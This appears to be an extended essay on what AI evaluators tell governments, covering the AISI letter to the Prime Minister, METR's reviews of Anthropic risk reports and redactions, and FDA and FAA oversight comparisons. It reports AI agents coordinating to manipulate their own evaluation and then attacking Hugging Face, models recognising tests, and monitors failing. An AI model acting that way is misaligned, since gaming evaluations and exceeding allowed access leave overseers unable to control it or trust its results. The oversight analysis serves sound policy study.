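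A technical adviser can check the practice tasks, the elicitation and possible contamination, at least when the danger comes from human attackers. The adviser can ask grid engineers about the tasks, compare the evaluator's tools and budget with an attacker's, and read the logs for signs of cheating. If the developer won't share its training data, the adviser can test for contamination by writing a few new tasks of similar difficulty and seeing whether the model's score drops.

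Nobody can yet establish that a model that has recognised a test without saying so would behave the same way in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a promising 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But they knew what they had trained the model to hide, and most outside evaluators can't adjust a developer's model in this way. For a model that might cause harm on its own, nobody can show that the list of threats is complete or that elicitation has drawn out everything the model can do.

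A regulator should avoid making a release depend on any of these. If the developer's case rests on the claim that the model would never attack a grid unprompted, the regulator can ask for a safeguard that works even if the claim is false, such as keeping the model off the computers that control the grid.

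## What do AI evaluators tell governments, and what is left out?

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs two passages from a letter dated the day before. The letter, from the government's own evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was about companies that use AI to build better AI.

### A letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office published it on the afternoon Burnham quoted it. The MP Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, had asked Burnham about AI systems that improve AI, and later published the exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

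The directors stated without qualification that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and said there is evidence that this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, if nothing changes, AI may improve too quickly for people to keep supervising and controlling it, which could cause serious harm.

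Betz would probably approve of the hedging, because hardly anyone could dispute the conclusion. But the conclusion would be true whether the chance of losing control were 2 percent or 60 percent. The directors may have had no better estimate, and an invented number would have been worse. Still, as Sherman Kent found, people who hear a vague phrase tend to assign their own probability to it. Just after reading out how uncertain recursive self-improvement was, Burnham told the MPs that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". This didn't contradict the passage, and he had also been talking to the AI companies, but the MPs heard a firmer message from him than from the passage he had read.

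### The evidence in the letter

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, goes through the letter's evidence. Some of the figures come from the companies. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day the researcher works, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

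These figures show how much work the companies give to AI, not how much faster their research goes. Six days of agent work may achieve less than one day of a researcher's if most of it goes into failed attempts. Because high figures may please investors but worry regulators, the companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate them. A minister would need to know what Anthropic means by "leads" before giving the 26 percent much weight.

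AISI's own tests are stronger evidence, at least about oversight. In 85 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A good result from such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

When the AI model Astra monitored another AI model, it missed 19 percent of known rule violations, but it missed 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Extra information is sure to be harmless only if the reader uses it perfectly, as Blackwell's theorem assumes, and this monitor clearly did not. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified. A minister who knew only that the monitor could read the reasoning would probably have counted it as an advantage.

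People check very little of the work done by the agents on Anthropic's internal platform, where about 30,000 run at once. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of that work, and people read roughly 50 of them. Suppose 100 of the flagged records showed serious misbehaviour. If the reviewers picked 50 records at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that they saw none of the 100. If another program had ranked the records well and the reviewers read the 50 most suspicious, all 50 might show serious misbehaviour. A minister deciding whether to require more human review therefore needs to know how Anthropic chooses the 50.

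The most concrete evidence is a July incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's own figures to accept that it happened.

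### What the letter could justify

Burnham used the letter to start a negotiation. He wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He proposed four principles: people should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave the most prominence to human control.

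The letter is good enough for that purpose. Suppose that losing control of an AI system would do 1,000 units of harm, halting the training of new models would do 100, and holding talks would do 1. Talks are worth holding if they reduce the chance of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points, while a halt has to reduce it by more than 10. A "highly uncertain" belief can easily justify talks, but it doesn't show whether a halt would be worthwhile. To decide that, Burnham would need a rough probability of losing control, some idea of how soon it might happen, and evidence that a halt would reduce the danger.

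AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times, and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This point bears more directly on regulation. Barnett and Thiergart would take it as a reason to stop developers from relying on such methods until they can justify them. A government would need to know the probability of disaster only if it put the burden of proof on the regulator rather than on developers.

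Burnham also told the committee that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, but he didn't say how many. That could mean three attacks in six months followed by four in November, or 300 followed by 400. Organisations may also have become better at noticing when an attacker has used AI. Before spending on defences, a minister should ask for both counts and check whether the way of counting had changed.

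AISI published a longer explanation for the public, its *Technical primer*, on the same day. The primer covers reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up, and notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also describes the evidence that would help governments follow what is happening. AISI can ask for that evidence but can't require it.

### Access by invitation

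AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no legal power to demand a model, a log or a document. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. The arrangement has worked quite well. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. It also records an MP challenging the government in a Commons question about relying on voluntary commitments of this kind. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of a parliamentary science committee asked in a letter on UK Parliament's website whether those commitments were still sufficient.

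In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer to an MP dated 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI has strong relationships with developers and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That may be accurate, but according to ai-monitor's account of AISI's letter, companies use their best models internally for months before any government evaluator gets access, and never release some of them. If "deployment" means public release, the testing comes after much of the internal use that worried AISI.

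The omission matters little to someone deciding whether the public should have a model, but a great deal to someone deciding whether to regulate the use of AI to build AI, because that happens inside the companies. An MP could get the missing information by asking how many models AISI had tested before the developer's own staff began to use them.

Voluntary access also affects what AISI can put in a letter. An evaluator that depends on goodwill has some reason to be gentle, though the directors did not leave out OpenAI's embarrassing incident. A harder problem is that outsiders can't see what AISI asked for and didn't get. Suppose it asked three companies for their monitoring records and one refused. A letter based on the other two might be accurate but still too favourable, since the company with the worst records has the most reason to refuse. A short list of refused requests would let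 the Prime Minister allow for this.

How well readers can check a government evaluator's work also depends on what the government publishes. Because AISI disclosed that its sabotage tests used an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, readers can see that the result might not hold for the finished model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may know more about GPT-5.6 Sol than AISI does, but outsiders can't judge whether the model deserved its clearance while the American testing framework remains unpublished.

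### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

Neither government relies only on its own evaluators. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its models, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

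METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research alone.

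Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 employees received the survey, 19 answered that the model could not do their research, and one left the question blank. At 95 percent confidence, 19 "no" answers cannot rule out that up to 15 percent of a larger group would have said "yes". Counting the blank as a twentieth "no" lowers that limit only to 14 percent. The small sample is therefore a much more serious fault than the miscount, unless the employee who left the question blank thought the model could do the research.

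METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence when many people have used a model for months, but it would be much weaker if only Anthropic's staff could use the model.

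If a minister had heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic, it probably wouldn't have mattered for a decision about Opus 4.6, since the conclusion held up. It could have mattered a lot for a decision about the next model. A minister who believed that the survey had shown the risk to be low would be inclined to accept another survey, and wouldn't know to ask again for the other evidence on which METR's agreement rested.

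A reader of the February report also couldn't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey, but only summarised their results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out of the report.

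### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how an accurate sentence can leave out information that a decision depends on. The public version described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

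The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's contribution to that research must be a plausible explanation for the faster improvement, rather than something like more computing power. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted material. From the public evidence, she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

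The August sentence did truthfully give Anthropic's best estimate. But a regulator would want to know how far below the threshold the estimate was, as in the release case, where the chance of danger was only just under it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates two questions that the sentence combined. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The private version would not have changed a minister's decision about whether those models were too dangerous to use, but a minister who planned to step in once Anthropic reached its threshold could have been misled into waiting.

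### Examples that point one way

In October, METR reviewed another section of the August report, on how models might misbehave in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had called the risk low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

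Unlike the miscounted survey answer, this omission could easily change a decision. Suppose a minister must decide whether Anthropic may give its next model wider access to the company's computers. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it may stay low with a more capable model, but if it is low because the present model isn't capable enough, the new model may remove the only good reason for confidence. A reader of the public report would be more likely to believe that the monitoring works than someone who had seen the examples.

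METR couldn't publish the examples, but it could tell readers which conclusion they supported. That is a large part of what the minister needs. The minister also learns that the examples exist and can ask Anthropic about them.

The October review suggests that a trusted evaluator's verdict may not be enough. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is low" is true, and a minister who deferred to METR would be right about the July models. But the minister might then approve the next model for a reason that METR had rejected.

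### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed assessment appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

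METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured progress on a scale that combines scores from many tests. The last column below divides 12 months by each estimated factor to show how long Anthropic would now need to make what used to be a year's progress.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up | Months for a former year's progress |
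|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 8.0 to 4.3 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 10.9 to 4.1 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Suppose a regulator used to test Anthropic's models once a year and wants to see no more progress between tests than before. Under the main estimate, it should now test them about every six months. Under the lowest figure in the table, every 11 months would be enough. A regulator told only that progress is "twice as fast" would hire staff for two rounds of testing a year without knowing that one round might be nearly enough, or that it might need three.

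METR reported its result in more than one way, which is good practice when reasonable analysts could make different choices. It also offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The difference matters to a regulator because the first explanation would mean that part of the speed-up never happened.

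METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the rise and other causes for about 0.2. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7, which is below Anthropic's threshold. But as Cotra describes the policy, the overall rate only has to double and AI only has to be a plausible explanation, so the 1.7 figure doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. An official who wants to use the threshold must therefore know whether it applies to the total or to AI's share.

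Others soon repeated the finding. The Associated Press, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. AISI's letter also cited METR's estimate. A minister who saw the assessment, the news story and the letter might count three sources, but all three depend on one team's reading of one company's data. Anthropic's own broad agreement is stronger evidence than another repetition because the company has seen all the evidence, though it also has a stake in the result.

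### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended significantly on that information. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

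Earlier, in March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage whose public version lacked five passages that METR had read. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Its readers therefore knew that the public evidence was close to the evidence METR had used, whereas readers of the November assessment knew that it was not.

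METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, although METR found some hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Such a table lets a regulator see how much of the reasoning is missing and ask about particular items, which is impossible when a report simply omits them, but it doesn't give anyone enough to repeat the reasoning.

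METR's account of the missing evidence might be enough for a decision if every informed reader would interpret that evidence the same way. But METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator might therefore have interpreted it differently. Outsiders can't check, because only METR's team and Anthropic's staff are known to have read it. Brinsa mentions that "most" of the METR staff on the project shared the main conclusion, which suggests that some did not.

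For some decisions the redactions hardly matter. A government deciding whether to take AI-driven research seriously could do so whether the factor is 1.4 or 1.9. But if a rule takes effect at a factor of 2, the redactions could affect whether it applies, because the public confidence interval includes 2 and the redacted evidence might have narrowed it.

### The committee's request

Byrne's committee wanted to read the missing evidence, so on 27 November he wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete assessment by 4 December, or an explanation for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Three days later he raised the redactions with Burnham, who answered that he had spoken to the leading companies and that even they had become worried about the pace.

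Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". In the letter, White gave this reason for the redactions in general and did not address them one by one. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

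The argument about other developers is a serious one. If the redacted pages describe how Anthropic made its research twice as fast, publishing them might help its rivals do the same, and so increase the danger that concerned the committee. But the company's commercial interest would justify the same redactions as the public's interest in safety, so an outsider can't tell which interest led to a particular redaction. METR saw the pages and had a right to report that material was missing, but not to decide whether it should be withheld.

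The argument is also weaker against a private reading than against publication. Byrne (2026) made this point in his answer, also dated 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but thought Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee. He said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. That would be a reason to limit the number of readers, for example to one or two technical advisers, not to refuse them all.

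The committee does not license models, so the full text would not change a decision about any particular release, but it might affect what the committee recommends to Parliament. If the redacted evidence pointed clearly to a factor well above 2, the case for new laws would be more urgent. The refusal is relevant to a different recommendation, on whether AISI or Parliament should have a legal power to demand such evidence. Even without the full text, the committee knows from the refusal that a company can agree with an evaluator's findings, call them serious, and still withhold the evidence for them from elected representatives.

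With a confidential copy, the committee's advisers could check whether METR had interpreted the ambiguous evidence sensibly, and MPs would have better grounds for believing the result. But MPs couldn't show that evidence to their constituents, who would have to trust the committee much as the committee now has to trust METR.

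## Who has to understand, and can that understanding be tested?

If Byrne's committee gets its confidential copy, a few advisers will read it closely and the MPs will sign the conclusions. Ministers and regulators, too, have seldom studied the evidence behind what they sign. Hardwig's physicists together knew something that none of them could have shown alone, and a department might understand an evaluation in the same way. But this helps only if the important part of that understanding reaches whoever makes the decision.

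### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever holds the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects suits them best. Some projects would be disastrous, so nobody picks one without information. A boss who has learned nothing therefore approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests are close enough.

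Suppose a regulator must decide about 100 models. Its own staff work out the best action for 20 of them. The evaluator works it out for 72 of the other 80, and the regulator follows the evaluator's advice. Nobody knows the best action for the remaining eight, and the regulator delays their release. The regulator signs all 100 decisions but controls only the 20 its staff worked out and the eight it delayed.

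More checking gives the regulator more control, but in the model it also makes the subordinate try less hard, because the boss will overrule more of the recommendations. Suppose extra staff raise the 20 cases to 40, while the evaluator now finds the answer in only 70 percent of the rest. Suppose also that each choice the regulator makes itself is worth 1 and a delay is worth nothing. If following the evaluator is worth 0.8, the extra staff lower the total from 77.6 to 73.6. If it is worth only 0.5, they raise the total from 56 to 61. On these numbers, a regulator should spend more on its own staff when the advice comes from the developer than when it comes from a laboratory with no stake in the release.

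The loss of effort may not occur in safety testing, since an evaluator who expects someone to check the logs may be more careful. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and these seem to apply directly to a minister with ten decisions to make before a Friday release date.

### An agency that reruns the analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps much of the real authority over drug approvals because companies have to send it data on each patient in a trial as well as their conclusions. The agency's statisticians can repeat a company's main analysis, change its assumptions and see whether the result holds. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals to check the data against the original records. This level of access is unusual. The European Medicines Agency long worked mainly from companies' own analyses,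 and began a pilot project on patient-level data only in 2022.

The diabetes drug Avandia shows what such access can reveal. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had run a trial of about 4,400 patients that seemed to ease fears about heart attacks. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through individual patients' records and found at least a dozen people on Avandia whose serious heart problems were missing from the trial's count. No summary would have shown him this. The agency restricted the drug, partly because of other studies, and ordered an independent review of the trial's records. Researchers at Duke University got much the same result as the original trial, which largely removed the reasonable doubt Marciniak had raised, and in 2013 the agency lifted most of the restrictions.

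The person in charge of a regulator can overrule its expert staff. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after two trials of the same design had given conflicting results. The agency's own statistical reviewer thought the evidence did not show a benefit. Of its 11 outside advisers, ten rejected the more favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Senior officials approved the drug on a different ground, that it removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen.

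The officials who approved Aduhelm had enough information. Because the FDA published its reviews, outsiders could see that its statistician had disagreed and ask the officials to justify overruling him. An institution that understands an evaluation can still make a bad decision, but its officials will find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew about the problems.

### The software that changed after the briefing

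The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's new 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to trigger it, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it, and it could start again after the pilots had corrected it.

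The transport department's Inspector General reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. If an institution knows whatever any of its staff know, then the FAA knew about the change. But that knowledge didn't help the officials who approved the training, because nobody had connected the stronger software to their decision.

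Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. Better information didn't immediately solve the problem either. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it had warned pilots and expected a fix from Boeing.

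An FDA statistician could have noticed a figure rising from 0.6 to 2.5, because the agency would have held both files. The FAA's engineers mostly had Boeing's account of the design, and nobody had sent them the updated account. A regulator of AI models could copy the FDA more easily than the FAA could, because AI evaluations already produce machine-readable logs. Its staff could rescore Birch's 39 attempts in a few days and would find the 13 crashes. Congress chose something in between for aircraft. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and stops the FAA from delegating certain findings about them until its own staff have examined the assumptions about how pilots react.

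### What the person who signs should write down

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to record what a decision-maker understands. They worry that a good safety case no longer shows, as it once did, that the engineers who wrote it understood the system. Companies are in a hurry, and AI can write a coherent document whose argument no person has followed.

Their method therefore calls for two separate documents. Technical experts write one that sets out the safety argument, its evidence and its simplifications, and explains why these are good enough for the decision. The decision-maker writes the other, a personal statement in which they claim to understand enough to decide on that basis. This statement has to cover the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives.

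The decision-maker marks each part of the statement as "direct grasp" or "warranted deference". Direct grasp means they can reconstruct and defend that part of the case themselves. If they defer, they must still know what the part contributes to the case and state why the people who produced it deserve trust. For example, a minister could write "I rely on our engineer for this because she has read the logs", but not just "the experts are satisfied".

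Five abilities count as evidence of understanding. The table applies them to a minister who has to decide on Birch's report, which records 13 crashes and no break-ins in the 26 completed attempts.

| Ability | A question for the minister |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why do 26 attempts without a break-in make danger less likely? |
| Explain | What would you tell the manager of a grid company that this pass covers? |
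| Predict | What would you decide if the model would have broken in during three of the attempts that crashed? |
| Challenge | What is wrong with a note that reads "no break-ins in 39 attempts"? |
| Revise | What would have to change before you could approve the release? |

The third question has a definite answer. On the same assumptions as before, three break-ins in 39 attempts would mean a 5.2 percent chance of danger, just above the 4.8 percent threshold, so the minister should delay. The minister doesn't need to do the calculation, only to say that three break-ins would make the decision very close and that someone should find out what happened in the crashed attempts.

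### A register for the release case

The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not grasp. Each entry records how much the decision-maker understands and, separately, whether the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues accept a gap that makes no difference. If the decision does depend on the missing point, the decision-maker must learn more, defer with a stated reason, or refuse to decide. The minister's register might look like this:

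| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Birch's software passes commands to the model | Its role only | No, if the attempts ran properly | Nothing |
| Why 13 attempts crashed | None | Yes | Birch repairs the software and repeats the test before the minister signs |
| Whether two hours was long enough | Partial | Yes | The minister defers to the department's engineer, who read the logs and found the model stuck within ten minutes in every completed attempt |
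| How closely the practice grid resembles a real one | Partial | Yes | The minister defers to engineers from two grid companies, who compared it with their own systems |
| Whether the model held back because it recognised the test | None, and nobody can be sure | Yes, for a full release | The minister considers a limited release that keeps the model away from control systems |

The top two rows concern the same software. A minister who had not heard about the crashes would have written only the top one, and would have treated the gap in their understanding as harmless. Judging whether such a gap matters therefore takes some knowledge of the subject. The method partly deals with this by having the experts describe where their own account is incomplete. Having the department's engineer fill in the third column before seeing the minister's answers would be safer still.

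In the last row, the decision changes because the evidence can't get any better. Something similar happened when Barrett and colleagues tried out their method. Over 12 weeks, four people played experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They started from a real Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model could pursue hidden aims. But that case covered use inside Google, and reviewers took the "severe harm" it ruled out to mean losses above $1 billion, while the fictional company wanted losses below $10 million. The team couldn't make a case for using the agent as first planned, so it narrowed the question to whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence.

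### Would the tests work?

Barrett and colleagues designed tests for the five abilities but have not yet tried them. In these tests, a decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible computer-written argument. Nobody knows whether people who pass such tests make better decisions. The only evidence so far is that preparing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the technical case themselves.

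Ministers may do badly at finding a planted flaw, because the task is much like the one Kovera gave to judges, who treated sound and flawed research almost alike. The tests might then show only that most ministers fail, which would be awkward because no civil servant can stop a minister from deciding. A minister could also learn the answers by heart, though questions about changed circumstances are harder to prepare for. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be particularly important to demonstrate.

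Ministers will also be tempted to fill in the register dishonestly. If a minister writes "none" next to a point on which the decision depends, an opponent can use that as evidence in court, particularly in countries where the minister must personally know the material facts. The minister could avoid this by falsely writing that the decision does not depend on that point. An auditor could compare a sample of registers with the technical reports to see how often this happens.

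The method also leaves open how long a chain of deference can be. In a company, the chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If each of these three steps preserves an important caveat nine times in ten, the caveat reaches the chief executive only 73 percent of the time. A minister could check for lost caveats by asking the person who ran the test one question from the table directly and comparing the answer with the briefing.

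### Ways to buy understanding

A regulator that doesn't understand an evaluation can hire experts who do. Experts on its own staff are the most useful, because they work for the person who decides and can answer questions the same day. They are expensive, and an agency may struggle to keep them when AI companies pay more. The FDA covers much of this cost by charging drug companies fees, which are required by law, so a company can't withhold them because it dislikes the reviewers.

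Rival reviewers may cost less. Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why. Suppose a regulator asks one investigator for evidence both for and against a release, and bases the investigator's pay on the regulator's decision. Once the investigator has found evidence for one side, equally good evidence for the other would cancel it out and leave the regulator undecided again, so the investigator gains nothing by looking for it. Two investigators, each arguing one side, will both keep searching. But each may hide evidence that doesn't help their side, so the regulator still needs someone who can follow the argument between them.

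A regulator can also rely on outside auditors if it knows how much their audits establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026:

| Level | What it offers | Can auditors do it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best practice of early 2026, relying heavily on what the company says and mostly about a particular system | Yes; proposed as the baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the whole company | Proposed as the near-term goal for the leading developers |
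| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

A minister would learn more from an audit's level than from the word "audited". A company that wanted to deceive its auditors might still succeed at level 2, so a minister whose decision depends on the company's honesty shouldn't rely on any audit now available. Under the proposal, each finding would also have conditions attached and would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. The FAA's approval of pilot training would have lapsed under that rule when Boeing changed MCAS, if someone had reported the change. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator that began as a nonprofit, helped write the proposal, and both organisations would gain work from it.

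A level measures how far to trust an audit, but knowing the level is different from understanding the audit. A minister who knows that Birch's work is at level 2 still doesn't know whether the practice grid resembles a real grid.

### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

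Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. Anthropic could not veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

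A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. If the scopes don't overlap, a minister should not count four favourable reports as four opinions on the same question, because no assessor could catch another's mistake.

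Giving evaluators more access does not always mean that the public learns more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Sixteen days later, METR published an assessment based on its work inside the company. Anthropic could not veto that assessment but redacted it heavily, which left outsiders with less of the evidence behind its conclusions than they had for the earlier review.

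Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. That would still leave a gap between the evaluators and the government. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, embedding gives METR some of the information that brings real authority, but Anthropic controls how much of it METR may pass on, and the regulator gains only that much. FDA reviewers, by contrast, work for the agency that makes the decision.

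### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered in September that METR could not play that part, for several reasons:

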